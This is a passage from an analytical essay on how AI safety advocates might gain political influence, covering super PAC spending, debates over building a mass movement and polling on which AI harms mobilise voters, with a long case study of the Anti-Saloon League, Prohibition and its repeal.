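Research on votes is less clear. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review which found that more than three-quarters of studies of campaign finance were inconclusive or contradicted the rest. They explain that the usual comparisons can make money look powerful when donors give to legislators who already agree with them, and useless when donors concentrate on doubtful ones. Studies that count only money spent also miss threats that work, because a legislator who gives in early may never have a dollar spent for or against him.

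*Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the votes of 212 House Democrats on the two crypto bills. It measured the net crypto money behind each member, counting donations and super PAC spending for the member minus spending against, and controlled for the member's ideology, how rich the district was and its Hispanic share of the population. Each extra $1,000 went with 0.2% higher odds of voting for the GENIUS Act and 0.1% higher odds of voting for the CLARITY Act, though the CLARITY result was at the edge of statistical significance.

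At those percentages, an extra $100,000 would raise a member's odds of voting yes by about 22%, enough to move an even chance to about 55%. But more than half of the Democrats had received less than $10,000, and for them the implied effect is at most half a percentage point, so money received can't account for most of the 102 Democratic votes. Conservative Democrats were also more likely to vote yes, and they may have attracted more money because the industry expected their support. An earlier study by the same researchers followed Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 and later had chances to weaken them. Each $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9% higher odds of switching sides. Existing differences in ideology are a less likely explanation for that result, because every legislator in the study had first voted for the reforms.

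It is also unclear how many votes campaign advertising wins. Eth claims only that ads "(somewhat)" help. He expects the first spending in a primary, which makes an unknown candidate's name familiar, to help much more than later spending on voters who already know of the candidates. Fairshake's results can't test this, because it chose many races it expected to win and others spent heavily in those races too. One of them set a record for spending on a House seat, according to Axios' *How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (2024). A threat to spend can still work when no one knows the true effect, because a nervous legislator only has to believe that $10 million of hostile ads might be enough to defeat them.

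### Eth's forecast

In his thread, Eth predicted that, "unless something changes", the AI industry would gain about as much power over Congress as crypto had. Proposals to regulate AI would stall, most elected officials would be nervous about even criticising the industry, and it would have an effective veto over almost all AI legislation. He expected exceptions only for minor measures or those the industry was content with. He gave no date or probability.

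About two months later, Public First launched with plans to spend $50–100 million in the 2026 elections. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Eth now thought that the new group could successfully push back, and that the two sides' combined spending might even help those who wanted regulation. Politicians who could get money from either side would be free to follow the voters, most of whom wanted AI regulated, and the fight would make AI a more salient issue. Because each extra dollar has less effect than the one before, Public First could also spend half as much as its rival and still have well over half the effect.

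The original forecast can no longer be proven wrong, because its condition no longer holds, but the revised one still can be, at least in part. Eth expected AI to matter more to voters after the spending, and he thought Leading the Future's support might hurt candidates who accepted it. Polls and campaign messages can show whether either happened. The larger claim, about who gained power, depends on what Congress does next. A binding federal law that Leading the Future opposed would support Eth's revised view. If Congress overrode state AI laws and put little in their place, the original forecast would look more accurate.

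### One large fund or many small ones

In *The Flood*, Leicht agrees that political money can help AI safety but thinks advocates are preparing to spend it badly. Employees of the leading AI companies are about to become very rich as their employers go public, and many of them care about AI risk and are unhappy with how the government has handled it. Leicht finds it distasteful that their money would shape politics, but he expects large sums to enter AI politics even if everyone worried about safety abstains. If donors spend well, they could help presidential candidates in 2028 find a way to talk about AI risk and push a divided Congress to act.

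Leicht objects to sending all the money through a few similar organisations. Opponents can easily identify a single cluster of groups and raise money against it, and they can often spoil its plans for a fraction of what it spends. When there are only two networks, a victory for one is a defeat for the other, so both are drawn into the same races. Eth expected a contest between two rich sides to free politicians to follow public opinion, but Leicht thinks it is scaring them away from the subject. He writes that congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take a position on AI.

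Leicht would rather have "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". A Republican outside the party mainstream might listen to a donor worried about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about the dangers but refuse to deal with groups connected to AI companies. Separate organisations could approach each politician in terms that politician's voters would accept, which matters because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. These groups would need experienced campaign staff, tested messages and a reputation in Washington. All of these take time to build, so Leicht wants donors to announce what they would fund before they have the money. He accepts that the groups would sometimes fight one another and that good operatives wouldn't let donors dictate their tactics.

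According to Leicht, supporters of a single fund argue that Democrats will lead on regulating technology and can't do so against opposition from labour unions, child safety groups and the public, so advocates should join that coalition and put all their resources behind it. Leicht replies that money is most useful for getting politicians interested in an issue and giving them enough backing to hold their position. He thinks any money beyond that, which goes into trying to win hard elections, achieves much less.

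He says less about deterrence, where a large fund has its clearest advantage. AIPAC can influence legislators it has never opposed because, in Alexander's account, everyone knows it might put $10 million into an obscure race. If a dozen groups divided $100 million equally, none could afford to do that even once. Smaller groups may be better at persuading politicians to take an interest in AI, but they would do less to make politicians afraid to vote against them.

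The crypto industry has begun to split. Fairshake's help for Democrats in Arizona and Michigan annoyed some of the industry's Republicans, and in August 2025 the investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss said they would put $21 million into a new group that would support only conservative candidates. Such a group can raise money from donors who would never help a Democrat. But it has little influence over Democrats, because it will oppose them no matter how they vote on crypto.

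## The case for building public support first

A good briefing or a rich super PAC doesn't give a politician voters who will thank her for acting on AI risk. PauseAI met this problem in February 2026 at a conference it held in the European Parliament, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position but asked for more public support. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that this lack of public support explains why good briefings so often produce no action. They imagine an expert from ControlAI who convinces an MEP that AI could be catastrophic. The MEP still does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry her government is courting, and no voter has written to her about AI risk. If many of her constituents had been writing to her about it for six months, she could act on the same briefing and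 defend her decision to her colleagues.

PauseAI, a separate organisation from PauseAI US, wants to supply those constituents. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who thought politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, even a clumsy letter counts, because experts make the argument and the letter shows that a voter cared enough to write and may remember the issue at the next election. These voters are also meant to stop a sympathetic politician from backing down when industry lobbyists call.

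### Negotiators and protesters

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, made a similar case in 2023, drawing on her earlier work in animal advocacy. Several people in AI safety had told her they would rather build an AI version of the Humane League, a charity that presses food companies for animal welfare commitments, than appeal to the public. Elmore replied that the Humane League holds protests. It also works alongside far more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members break into factory farms at night, remove animals and film what they find. Companies are more willing to make voluntary commitments when the alternative is worse. The Good Food Institute, which promotes meat substitutes, can praise the meat producer Tyson for investing in a start-up while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson online.

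Elmore expected AI companies to behave the same way. Nonprofit evaluators had to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they tested, or risk losing access. She argued that with enough public alarm, the companies might beg for the tests to keep the government away. Legislators with voters behind them could also concede less to industry. Segerie, who prefers private work, accepts part of this argument. In a discussion of *The invisible side of AI governance*, he points to his own concession that outside pressure may have created the conditions insiders used.

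Elmore's examples make the mechanism plausible, but they don't compare companies that faced protests with similar companies that didn't. Protesters and negotiators have also got on less well in AI than in her account of animal welfare. In a later interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused effective altruists and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic of selling out the cause. Protesters who treat negotiators as opponents may still frighten a company, but they will find it hard to coordinate with those negotiators.

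### Lasting support and a right to be heard

Supporters of a movement also expect public backing to protect a law after it passes. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder new to AI safety cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes internet platforms responsible for harmful content. The campaign behind it grew after the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke publicly about what Instagram's algorithm had shown her. More than half a million people later signed a petition to repeal the act. Parliament rejected repeal, and the government has since extended the act to AI chatbots. The act has remained in force after a change of government, which the founder attributes to politicians of every party being afraid to look careless about children.

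There is also a democratic argument for building public support first, because someone who speaks for a large membership has a claim on a minister's time that a private adviser lacks. By the founder's count, AI companies and their allies have had more than 530 meetings at ministerial level in Britain, and outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. PauseAI can't yet claim ministers' time through numbers alone. It has thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries, but its biggest protest, in London, drew about 300 people. It relies instead on polls, whose results depend on the wording. In 2023 YouGov found that 58–61% of American adults favoured a pause on AI research, but the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% when it repeated the poll.

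Favourable polls may do little to change policy. The founder cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that what average citizens wanted had almost no independent effect on what the government did. But the founder argues, much as Eth did about donors, that this holds only while an issue has low salience. A movement therefore has to get people who already agree with it to act.

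### Which harms move people to act

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, Social Change Lab called the distance between worry and action a "mobilization gap". It used a randomised trial in March 2026, registered in advance, to test which AI harms might close the gap. According to the founder's essay, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the Lab then measured how willing they were to act. On an index from 0 to 100, human extinction scored lowest, at 14, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships.

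The index presumably ranks the harms against one another, since a score of 100 can't mean that every reader was ready to act. An extinction score of 14 is therefore bad news for PauseAI's main message, but it doesn't mean that the message moves almost nobody. The trial also measured action as well as stated intentions, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

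People were more likely to act if the harm was happening now, if they were concerned for others, or if they were angry. No other emotion predicted action. The Lab could choose what people read but not how angry they became, so part of the link between anger and action may exist because some people are both easily angered and inclined to sign petitions.

In an earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues also found that existential risk performed worst, and this held in every demographic group. They suggest that people push away thoughts of their own death, struggle to imagine accelerating change, and see nobody to rescue in a story where everyone dies. Jobs and children had the most power to mobilise people in this study, but jobs came well below the environment in the British trial, so a campaign that chose its message from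 either study alone could easily choose badly.

Talking about extinction at least seems to draw little concern away from other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. "The public discourse shouldn't be 'either-or'", Gilardi told Huber of the University of Zurich. But their experiments measured concern, and the British trial suggests that concern and action do not always go together.

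### The Senate vote of July 2025

The main American example of public feeling affecting AI policy is the Senate's rejection of a moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans in Congress put the moratorium into a large budget bill in 2025, and the House approved a ten-year version. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits existing popular support for AI regulation. Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster and former Trump adviser, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, voiced it on the right. Senators believed the opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's defenders had no good answer to it. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks its contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

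Other explanations rely less on the public. State attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium, and they had their own powers to protect. Blackburn had agreed to a shorter, weaker version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor in the Senate, and then withdrew from the deal. After the deal collapsed, Cruz voted with the majority, so the tally greatly overstates how many senators strongly opposed the moratorium. The opponents were also defending the status quo, which Baumgartner and colleagues found is usually much easier than changing it.

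These accounts could all be partly true, and nobody has separated the effects of the factors they describe. Even on Leicht's account, senators responded to public feeling that they believed was spontaneous. He doubts that a movement organised by AI safety groups would have helped, and thinks it might have given the moratorium's supporters the counterargument they lacked.

### Leicht's objections and the replies

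Leicht's first objection is that AI safety advocates will have to keep changing what they ask for. A movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computing used in training, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Experts can drop a proposal when the technology changes, but members who have marched for it may feel betrayed. He compares such a movement to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but couldn't easily move them on to another.

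Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but a lower risk of extinction would not be visible. Leicht adds that the policies experts currently favour, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, are too small to inspire many people.

PauseAI's answer is to keep the demand simple and leave the details to others. Da Rui and Fournes call a pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. In the meantime, they think a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and that voters who care about catastrophic risk will help any serious safety law. Elmore likewise thought advocates should convey the spirit of a law and let legislators and experts write it. This is reasonable for a movement that has never had to change course, but Leicht doubts that PauseAI's leaders could replace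 the pause with something else and keep their members.

He also expects other grievances to take over. Because few people will join for arguments about losing control of AI, organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general. Those people outnumber the founders and have simpler demands. Politicians can then satisfy a call for "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing about severe risks. The Social Change Lab trial strengthens this objection, since the harms that attract the most recruits are the ones furthest from extinction.

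Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who called this attitude a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, that the groups that turn up will decide what the law contains, and that nobody else will ask for safety advocates' clauses if they stay away. McCoy also thinks that people worried about jobs and surveillance share an opponent with those worried about extinction, namely investors and executives who answer to no one. A shared opponent may hold a coalition together at a rally, but it would help less in a negotiation where a company offered money for retraining workers but no testing of its models.

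Leicht's last main objection is that organised support can discredit genuine public support. A politician cares about a movement of 5,000 people because she takes it as a sign that many more voters feel the same way, and she will stop doing so if she learns that a few donors paid to assemble it. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration already track who funds AI safety groups and discount advice that they can trace to major donors. They could start to discount calls from ordinary people too.

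PauseAI's small budget is a partial defence. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years, a tiny sum beside the super PACs' budgets, so its thousands of volunteers don't look like a purchased crowd. But da Rui and Fournes wrote their case partly to ask AI safety donors for more money, and getting it would create the link that Leicht warns about.

Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for people with a particular stake in AI. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. He thinks similar groups for workers or artists would be harder to take over, and that any mistakes they made would do less damage to AI safety organisations.

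### Radical groups and moderate ones

Elmore thinks radicals make moderates look reasonable. Leicht accepts that this can happen if people can tell the two apart, but he expects AI safety groups with shared funders to look alike to outsiders.

Most of the British evidence comes from Social Change Lab, which has an interest in the subject because it raises money to study movements and advises them. Its researcher Cathy Rogers told Transformer that Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular but made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups then won real policy changes. For the Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people on three occasions about climate change and climate activists. The Lab found no lasting damage to public support.

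Animal protests had less encouraging results. After activists disrupted the 2023 Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the issue had become more salient but described the overall signals as mixed. Social Change Lab tested several kinds of campaign in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* and found that disruptive protest appeared to worsen people's attitudes towards animals and reduce their willingness to help them. The Lab's later work suggests that this reaction fades.

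These studies mostly measured what the public thought of a cause. Leicht is more worried about whether officials will keep trusting expert organisations, which a survey of 2,000 voters can't measure. PauseAI tries to limit the danger by forbidding illegal activity and refusing to ally with groups it expects to foster violence. It uses protests to show how many people care, and leaves confrontation to others.

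On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat forum on Discord. In a statement quoted by Transformer, PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally" and rejected violence, intimidation and harassment of any kind. Membership of a public forum is not evidence that PauseAI encouraged him, but opponents can still use the connection against the group.

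### Safety law or general hostility

Leicht and the movement's supporters disagree most about what the public would demand once it was angry about AI. The supporters expect people who first became angry about a chatbot or a lost job to go on to support testing, incident reporting and limits on the most powerful models. Leicht expects the movement to end up with laws about chatbots and jobs, and a general dislike of AI that politicians can satisfy with little effort.

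Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) favours the optimists. It found that respondents supported six specific policies, including tighter export controls on AI chips and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Voters may not need to accept the argument about extinction to back a law that reduces the risk. But respondents give up nothing by approving of a policy in a survey, and Engagious had trouble making the danger credible to everyone. Warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei fairly often convinced liberals but failed with conservatives.

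Campaigns that start from broader grievances have so far asked for things other than rules on severe AI risks. Pull The Plug's *About Us* describes a British movement concerned about industries, communities and the environment, which wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. An assembly might choose strict safety rules or ignore severe risks altogether. In the United States, local opposition has stopped some data centres from being built without setting any rules for what companies run inside them. California's law on companion chatbots protects children but does not address the risk of losing control of AI.

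Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new data centres combines the two kinds of demand. As a commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* pointed out, it includes export controls, which critics had predicted a populist pause would leave out. The bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect workers, the environment, and humanity from existential risks. Someone who cared about severe risks evidently got that clause into the text. Keeping it will be harder if the bill's supporters can win votes by dropping it.

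## How national Prohibition was won and then repealed

The American campaign against alcohol had a large following among ordinary voters, and politicians feared it at elections. In January 1919 it won a constitutional amendment, the most secure kind of law in the American system. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating drinks nationwide. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed it in December 1933, and it is still the only amendment ever repealed. Prohibition is therefore an obvious test of whether a law won by electoral pressure can last without broad consent, although historians disagree about how much consent it had.

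### The Anti-Saloon League's method

Opponents of alcohol had already tried running their own candidates. Ley and Clayton report in *Constitutional Choices* that the Prohibition Party's best presidential result was 2.4% of the vote, in 1892. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had many members but also many causes, including vegetarianism. In 1893 Howard Hyde Russell, a minister and former lawyer, founded the Anti-Saloon League in Ohio to work on alcohol alone. He said its purpose was "administering political retribution", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, a profile of the League's chief strategist.

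The League ran no candidates. It asked politicians how they would vote on liquor and told its followers to support whoever gave the best answer, regardless of the politician's party, other opinions or private drinking. Most of the followers belonged to evangelical Protestant churches, where a League speaker could address voters every Sunday. Tens of thousands of churches gave money, and so did the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) reports that this money paid for lawyers, statisticians, publicists and a printing company, and that the League also hired private investigators to look into its opponents' lives and spread rumours about their finances.

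Wayne Wheeler, one of the League's first full-time employees and later its general counsel, told the journalist Lincoln Steffens that he worked "the way the bosses do it, with minorities". Suppose a "wet" legislator, one who opposes banning alcohol, would normally beat a "dry" rival by 52% to 48%. If 6% of the electorate switches to the rival, the wet legislator loses by 46% to 54%. Anything over 2% would have been enough, because each switched vote changes the gap by two.

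Some of the League's followers would have voted for the rival anyway. If half of the 6% already backed the rival, only three points would move, but the legislator would still lose 49% to 51%. In a safe seat that he expected to win 60% to 40%, he could lose all six points and still win with 54%.

The method also depended on wet voters not doing the same. If another 6% had deserted any candidate who turned dry, the two groups would have cancelled each other out. Brewers and distillers fought hard, but Kyvig (1979), in *Repealing National Prohibition*, writes that ordinary people who objected to a ban had no organisation to speak for them. Most of them presumably didn't think much about alcohol policy until they couldn't buy alcohol.

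A referendum gave the League no such advantage, because 6% of the voters cast only 6% of the votes on a yes-or-no question. The method worked best on legislators and could make them vote for a law that most of their constituents didn't want.

### Ohio

The League first showed its strength in Ohio, its home state, where it campaigned against 70 sitting legislators from both parties, nearly half the legislature. All of them lost. Some might have lost anyway, but the remaining legislators had reason to fear the League. The legislature then passed the League's main demand, a "local option" law that let voters ban saloons in their own communities.

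Governor Myron Herrick, a Republican, insisted on changes to the bill before he signed it. The League had got most of what it asked for, but it still set out to defeat him in 1905, even though he had won his first term by the largest margin in Ohio's history. It held more than 300 rallies against him. When the brewers' association wrote privately to its members asking them to help Herrick, Wheeler obtained the letter and sent thousands of photographed copies to churches on the Sunday before the election.

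Herrick lost, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won. His defeat is better evidence of the League's power than the 70 legislators, because a general turn against Republicans can't explain it. But the Democratic candidate was a well-known temperance advocate, so dry Republicans had an acceptable alternative.

### From dry towns to a national ban

Outside Ohio, the League also began with places where it could win. Humanities reports that nearly half the country's area was dry by 1913, and that the number of dry towns in New York State rose from 276 to 400. The area figure exaggerates the League's support, because the countryside went dry much more readily than the cities. Kyvig counts nine states with some form of prohibition by 1913. Most of these laws still allowed beer and wine, and many let residents order spirits by mail from elsewhere.

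In 1913 the League decided to seek a constitutional amendment. Congress had just overridden President Taft's veto of a law against shipping liquor into dry states, which showed how many votes the drys had. The new federal income tax also removed a practical objection, because the government could now manage without liquor taxes, which had supplied as much as 40% of federal revenue.

The League wanted an amendment because it didn't trust future voters. A small shift in Congress could be enough to repeal an ordinary law, and the immigrant population of the cities was growing. Wheeler wanted to win before Congress redistributed its seats after the 1920 census, because he expected the new seats to bring in "forty new wet Congressmen".

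The House voted for an amendment by 197 to 190 in December 1914, well short of the necessary two-thirds. The League then spent the equivalent of more than $50 million in 2010 money in a single year before the 1916 elections. In 1917 both chambers approved the amendment, and Kyvig's figures show almost no difference between the parties:

| Members voting | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
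| Senate Democrats | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Senate Republicans | 29 | 8 | 78% |
| House Democrats | 141 | 64 | 69% |
| House Republicans | 137 | 62 | 69% |

Neither national party had endorsed the amendment. The political scientists Ley and Clayton searched party platforms and major presidential speeches from 1872 to 1940. They found that one or both parties had repeatedly supported the other amendments of the period, on the income tax, the direct election of senators and votes for women, but that both were silent on a prohibition amendment. They think the Prohibition amendment is probably the only one since the Bill of Rights to succeed without the formal support of either major party.

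They explain this by the divisions within each party. Many southern Democrats were dry Methodists and Baptists, while many of the party's northern voters were Catholic immigrants who drank. Republicans had dry Protestants in the north and wealthy city-dwellers who disliked prohibition laws. A party that took either side would have lost some of its voters, at a time when national elections were often close. Party leaders therefore neither backed the amendment nor organised against it, and each member of Congress faced the League alone. Sending the question to the states also let national politicians get rid of it.

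The silence is well documented, but the party platforms don't prove that leaders chose an amendment in order to pass the problem on, though the votes are consistent with that motive.

### The First World War

After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the League used the war to promote Prohibition. Grain that went into alcohol could have fed soldiers. Many brewers had German names, and one League pamphlet called the liquor trade "un-American" and "pro-German". In 1918 a Senate inquiry found that beer companies had funded the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that opposed Prohibition, and had secretly helped to buy newspapers. Wheeler had started the inquiry and told a colleague that he didn't want this known.

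According to *Humanities*, Prohibition would probably have failed without the war. But five months before America joined the fighting, voters had already elected the Congress that would approve the amendment. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* attributes the two-thirds majorities to the 1916 elections and says prohibition was already widely popular. The war more likely sped up ratification by the states, which took only 13 months, and made opponents afraid to speak.

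### How much the public had agreed to

The best evidence that the public supported Prohibition comes from referendums on state liquor laws. Kyvig found that 23 states held them in the five years before ratification. Voters in 18 of these states approved some kind of ban, by majorities ranging from 52% in Colorado to 76% in Wyoming. Ohio rejected a ban twice before approving one, while California and Missouri rejected bans by wide margins. A public opposed to Prohibition would not have voted this way, but many of these people were voting for milder laws than the one they eventually got.

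Only Ohio held a popular vote on the federal amendment itself. Its legislature had ratified the amendment by 20 to 12 in one chamber and 85 to 29 in the other, but in November 1919 the voters rejected it by 479 votes out of about a million. The Supreme Court ruled that only the legislature's decision counted. The humorist Will Rogers wrote that Ohio was "voted wet by the people and dry by their misrepresentatives". Kyvig thinks that people forgot the 18 states that had voted dry, and that the episode left a lasting impression that a well-organised minority had imposed the law.

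The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress defined them in the Volstead Act of 1919, which Kyvig says Wheeler drafted. The Act banned any drink with more than 0.5% alcohol, including ordinary beer and wine. Even the temporary wartime ban had allowed drinks of up to 2.75%. Many people had assumed the amendment would ban only spirits, as many state laws did.

The League had enough power to pass the strict definition, but some of the congressmen who voted for it found it hard to justify to their constituents. Bates's hostile 1930 article, *From Temperance to Wheelerism*, quotes Wheeler on the congressional campaigns of 1920. Wheeler wrote that congressmen admitted they could not defend the claim that a drink with so little alcohol was in fact intoxicating, and that he had sent them prepared arguments.

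### Enforcement and new enemies

Drinking fell at first. But the Volstead Act allowed liquor for medical and religious use and let people keep what they already owned. The Yale Club in New York stored enough to last until repeal. The city's police commissioner once estimated that it had 32,000 illegal drinking places. The federal Prohibition Bureau was corrupt and short of money, and Wheeler bore some responsibility because he controlled its appointments.

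The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban but didn't divide the work between them. States gradually reduced their own enforcement efforts. Roberts (2001) considers the amendment's ambiguous wording a major reason enforcement failed.

The League's leaders disagreed: Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing house, wanted to teach people to give up alcohol, while Wheeler wanted strict enforcement and refused to compromise on beer. When the government added poison to industrial alcohol to stop people drinking it, Wheeler argued that the government had no duty to protect people who broke the law. In 1927 a senior League official publicly reprimanded Wheeler for tactless remarks, and he died that September.

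Penalties nevertheless became harsher, and in 1929 Congress made violations of the liquor laws a felony. Bates reports that Etta May Miller, a mother of ten, received a life sentence for a liquor offence in Michigan, where a fourth felony conviction meant life imprisonment. Nobody can know whether Cherrington's approach would have saved the law, but it would not have given opponents such cases to publicise.

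The League also insulted the fastest-growing part of the electorate. During the war it had attacked Germans, and afterwards it increasingly attacked other immigrants. Two of its leaders, William Anderson and the Methodist bishop James Cannon, disparaged Catholics. Prohibition took effect just as a majority of Americans came to live in cities, where many people believed the law was meant to punish them.

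Public opinion seems to have turned well before the Depression. According to The Mob Museum, 40% of people in a 1922 magazine poll wanted to modify the Volstead Act and another 20% wanted to repeal the Eighteenth Amendment. In a newspaper poll four years later, 81% wanted modification or repeal. Polls of the time were crude, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the 1922 result is even roughly right, more people then wanted to loosen Prohibition than to end it.

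### The repeal campaign

Unhappy voters still had no obvious way to change the Constitution. Repeal needed approval from 36 of the 48 states, so any 13 could block it, and the 13 smallest had less than 5% of the population. Senator Morris Sheppard, who had introduced the Prohibition amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

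William Stayton, a retired naval captain, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in November 1918. It achieved little until the late 1920s, when, according to Dighe's *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist*, the industrialist du Pont led its transformation into a well-financed campaign. Another wealthy member, John Raskob, became chairman of the Democratic Party in 1928. A separate women's organisation, led by Pauline Sabin, grew to about a million members.

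The Association copied the League's method, supporting candidates of either party who favoured repeal, much as single-issue super PACs do now. In the five months before the 1932 election, it spent more than $300,000 on congressional races. By Kyvig's account, that was almost a quarter of what the Democratic national committee spent.

By then the Depression had reduced income tax receipts, and the government needed the liquor taxes it had given up. Franklin Roosevelt told voters that legal beer alone would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Rockefeller, a former League donor, also turned against the ban, according to an Oxford University Press introduction to the Twenty-first Amendment.

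The Democratic platform of 1932 called for outright repeal, while the Republican one proposed letting states decide but keeping some federal control. This gave voters their first clear choice between the parties on Prohibition, and Kyvig writes that it tied the law's fate to the parties' fortunes. Roosevelt won in a landslide. Opponents of Prohibition had never won more than 187 votes in the House before the election, and afterwards the New York Times counted 343. On election day, voters in nine states also abolished their own prohibition laws, by more than four to one in New Jersey.

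Rural areas were overrepresented in state legislatures, which might have blocked repeal. The Association therefore wanted Congress to submit the amendment to special conventions, whose delegates voters would elect for that purpose alone. Congress had never tried this method. Ley and Clayton point out that legislatures still designed the conventions, so a determined legislature could have obstructed the process. In their view, the greater attraction of conventions was that state politicians no longer had to vote on a question that divided their own parties.

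Congress approved repeal by 63 to 23 in the Senate and 289 to 121 in the House. The first state ratified in April 1933 and the 36th in December. South Carolina was the only state whose convention voted no.

### Why it was repealed

The Depression best explains the timing of repeal. It was the main reason Roosevelt was elected, and it gave the government an urgent reason to want liquor revenue. But it can't explain why people had been turning against the Volstead Act since the early 1920s. Congress could also have raised revenue by legalising and taxing beer while leaving the amendment in place.

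The law's strictness better explains the earlier loss of support. Many who had voted for local or state bans never expected to lose beer, and the League refused to compromise on it. It is uncertain whether a concession would have saved the amendment. Congress legalised beer of 3.2% alcohol in the spring of 1933 and the states ratified repeal anyway, but by then the concession was more than ten years late. The Association would not have accepted it even in 1922, because it objected to any federal control of drinking, but with beer legal it would probably have found it much harder to recruit a majority.

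Humanities blames the League's pressure politics for provoking the resistance that led to repeal. The repeal campaign itself is hard to reconcile with this view, because the Association was also a single-issue pressure group, its rich donors were even more conspicuous, and the Twenty-first Amendment has lasted for more than 90 years. American pressure politics was also not the only cause of Prohibition. Schrad (2007) notes that ten countries adopted it during the same worldwide wave of temperance.

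Two other explanations of repeal are incomplete. Fletcher Dobyns, a Chicago lawyer and prohibitionist, claimed in 1940 that a few rich men had engineered it to shift their taxes onto drinkers. Kyvig replies that a small clique couldn't have won over so many states. Other writers have treated repeal as the inevitable result of the growth of cities, but Kyvig argues that unpopularity alone doesn't amend a constitution. People who broke the law did so privately, and bootleggers profited from the ban, so somebody else had to organise the opposition.

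The League's method did contribute to the failure, but less directly than Humanities suggests. It let Wheeler win a stricter law than the public had agreed to and then block changes that might have kept moderate supporters. It also made the law look safer than it was. Politicians who had voted dry out of fear had no reason to stay dry once they feared wet voters more, and quite a few members of Congress changed sides during the 1932 campaign. Alben Barkley of Kentucky, a former prohibitionist, called for repeal in a two-hour speech at that year's Democratic convention.

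The lesson for insider strategies is therefore fairly narrow. Millions of churchgoers supported the League, so it was not an ordinary insider group. Its work most resembled an insider strategy when Wheeler drafted the Volstead Act, secretly took part in the Senate inquiry and controlled appointments. Through these activities, the League gained more than its public support could sustain. A law won by electoral pressure can evidently last if it requires roughly what voters will accept, and the repealers had popular votes in 37 states as evidence that theirs did.

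### What outlasted repeal

Americans drank less after repeal than they had before Prohibition. Using federal tax records, Kyvig reports that consumption per person from 1936 to 1941 was only 60% of its 1915 level. Some of that fall must be due to the Depression, which left many people with less to spend, but it also came after a generation had grown up during nearly 14 years of Prohibition.

Regulation lasted too. Local governments had controlled most of the trade before Prohibition, and afterwards nearly every state set up its own system. Twenty-five states licensed private sellers by 1936, and 15 sold spirits through government shops. Almost all states stopped brewers and distillers from owning bars, because those owners had pushed barkeepers to sell as much as possible. Many states required bars to serve food with drinks, and some made customers sit at tables.

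The old saloon, the League's original target, never returned. State rules were part of the reason, but so were the refrigerator and the beer can, which made it easier to drink at home. In 1936 eight states still banned liquor outright, though six of them allowed beer. By 1940 only Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma still barred liquor sales, and people could buy 3.2% beer in all three.

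## Why same-sex marriage rights have lasted

The Anti-Saloon League lost public support after winning its law, whereas the American campaign for same-sex marriage began with very little. Around 1990, only 10–20% of Americans supported same-sex marriage, according to Klarman's *How Same-Sex Marriage Came to Be* (2013), and it was not legal anywhere in the world. On 26 June 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry in every state, and that right has remained in place through three changes of president.

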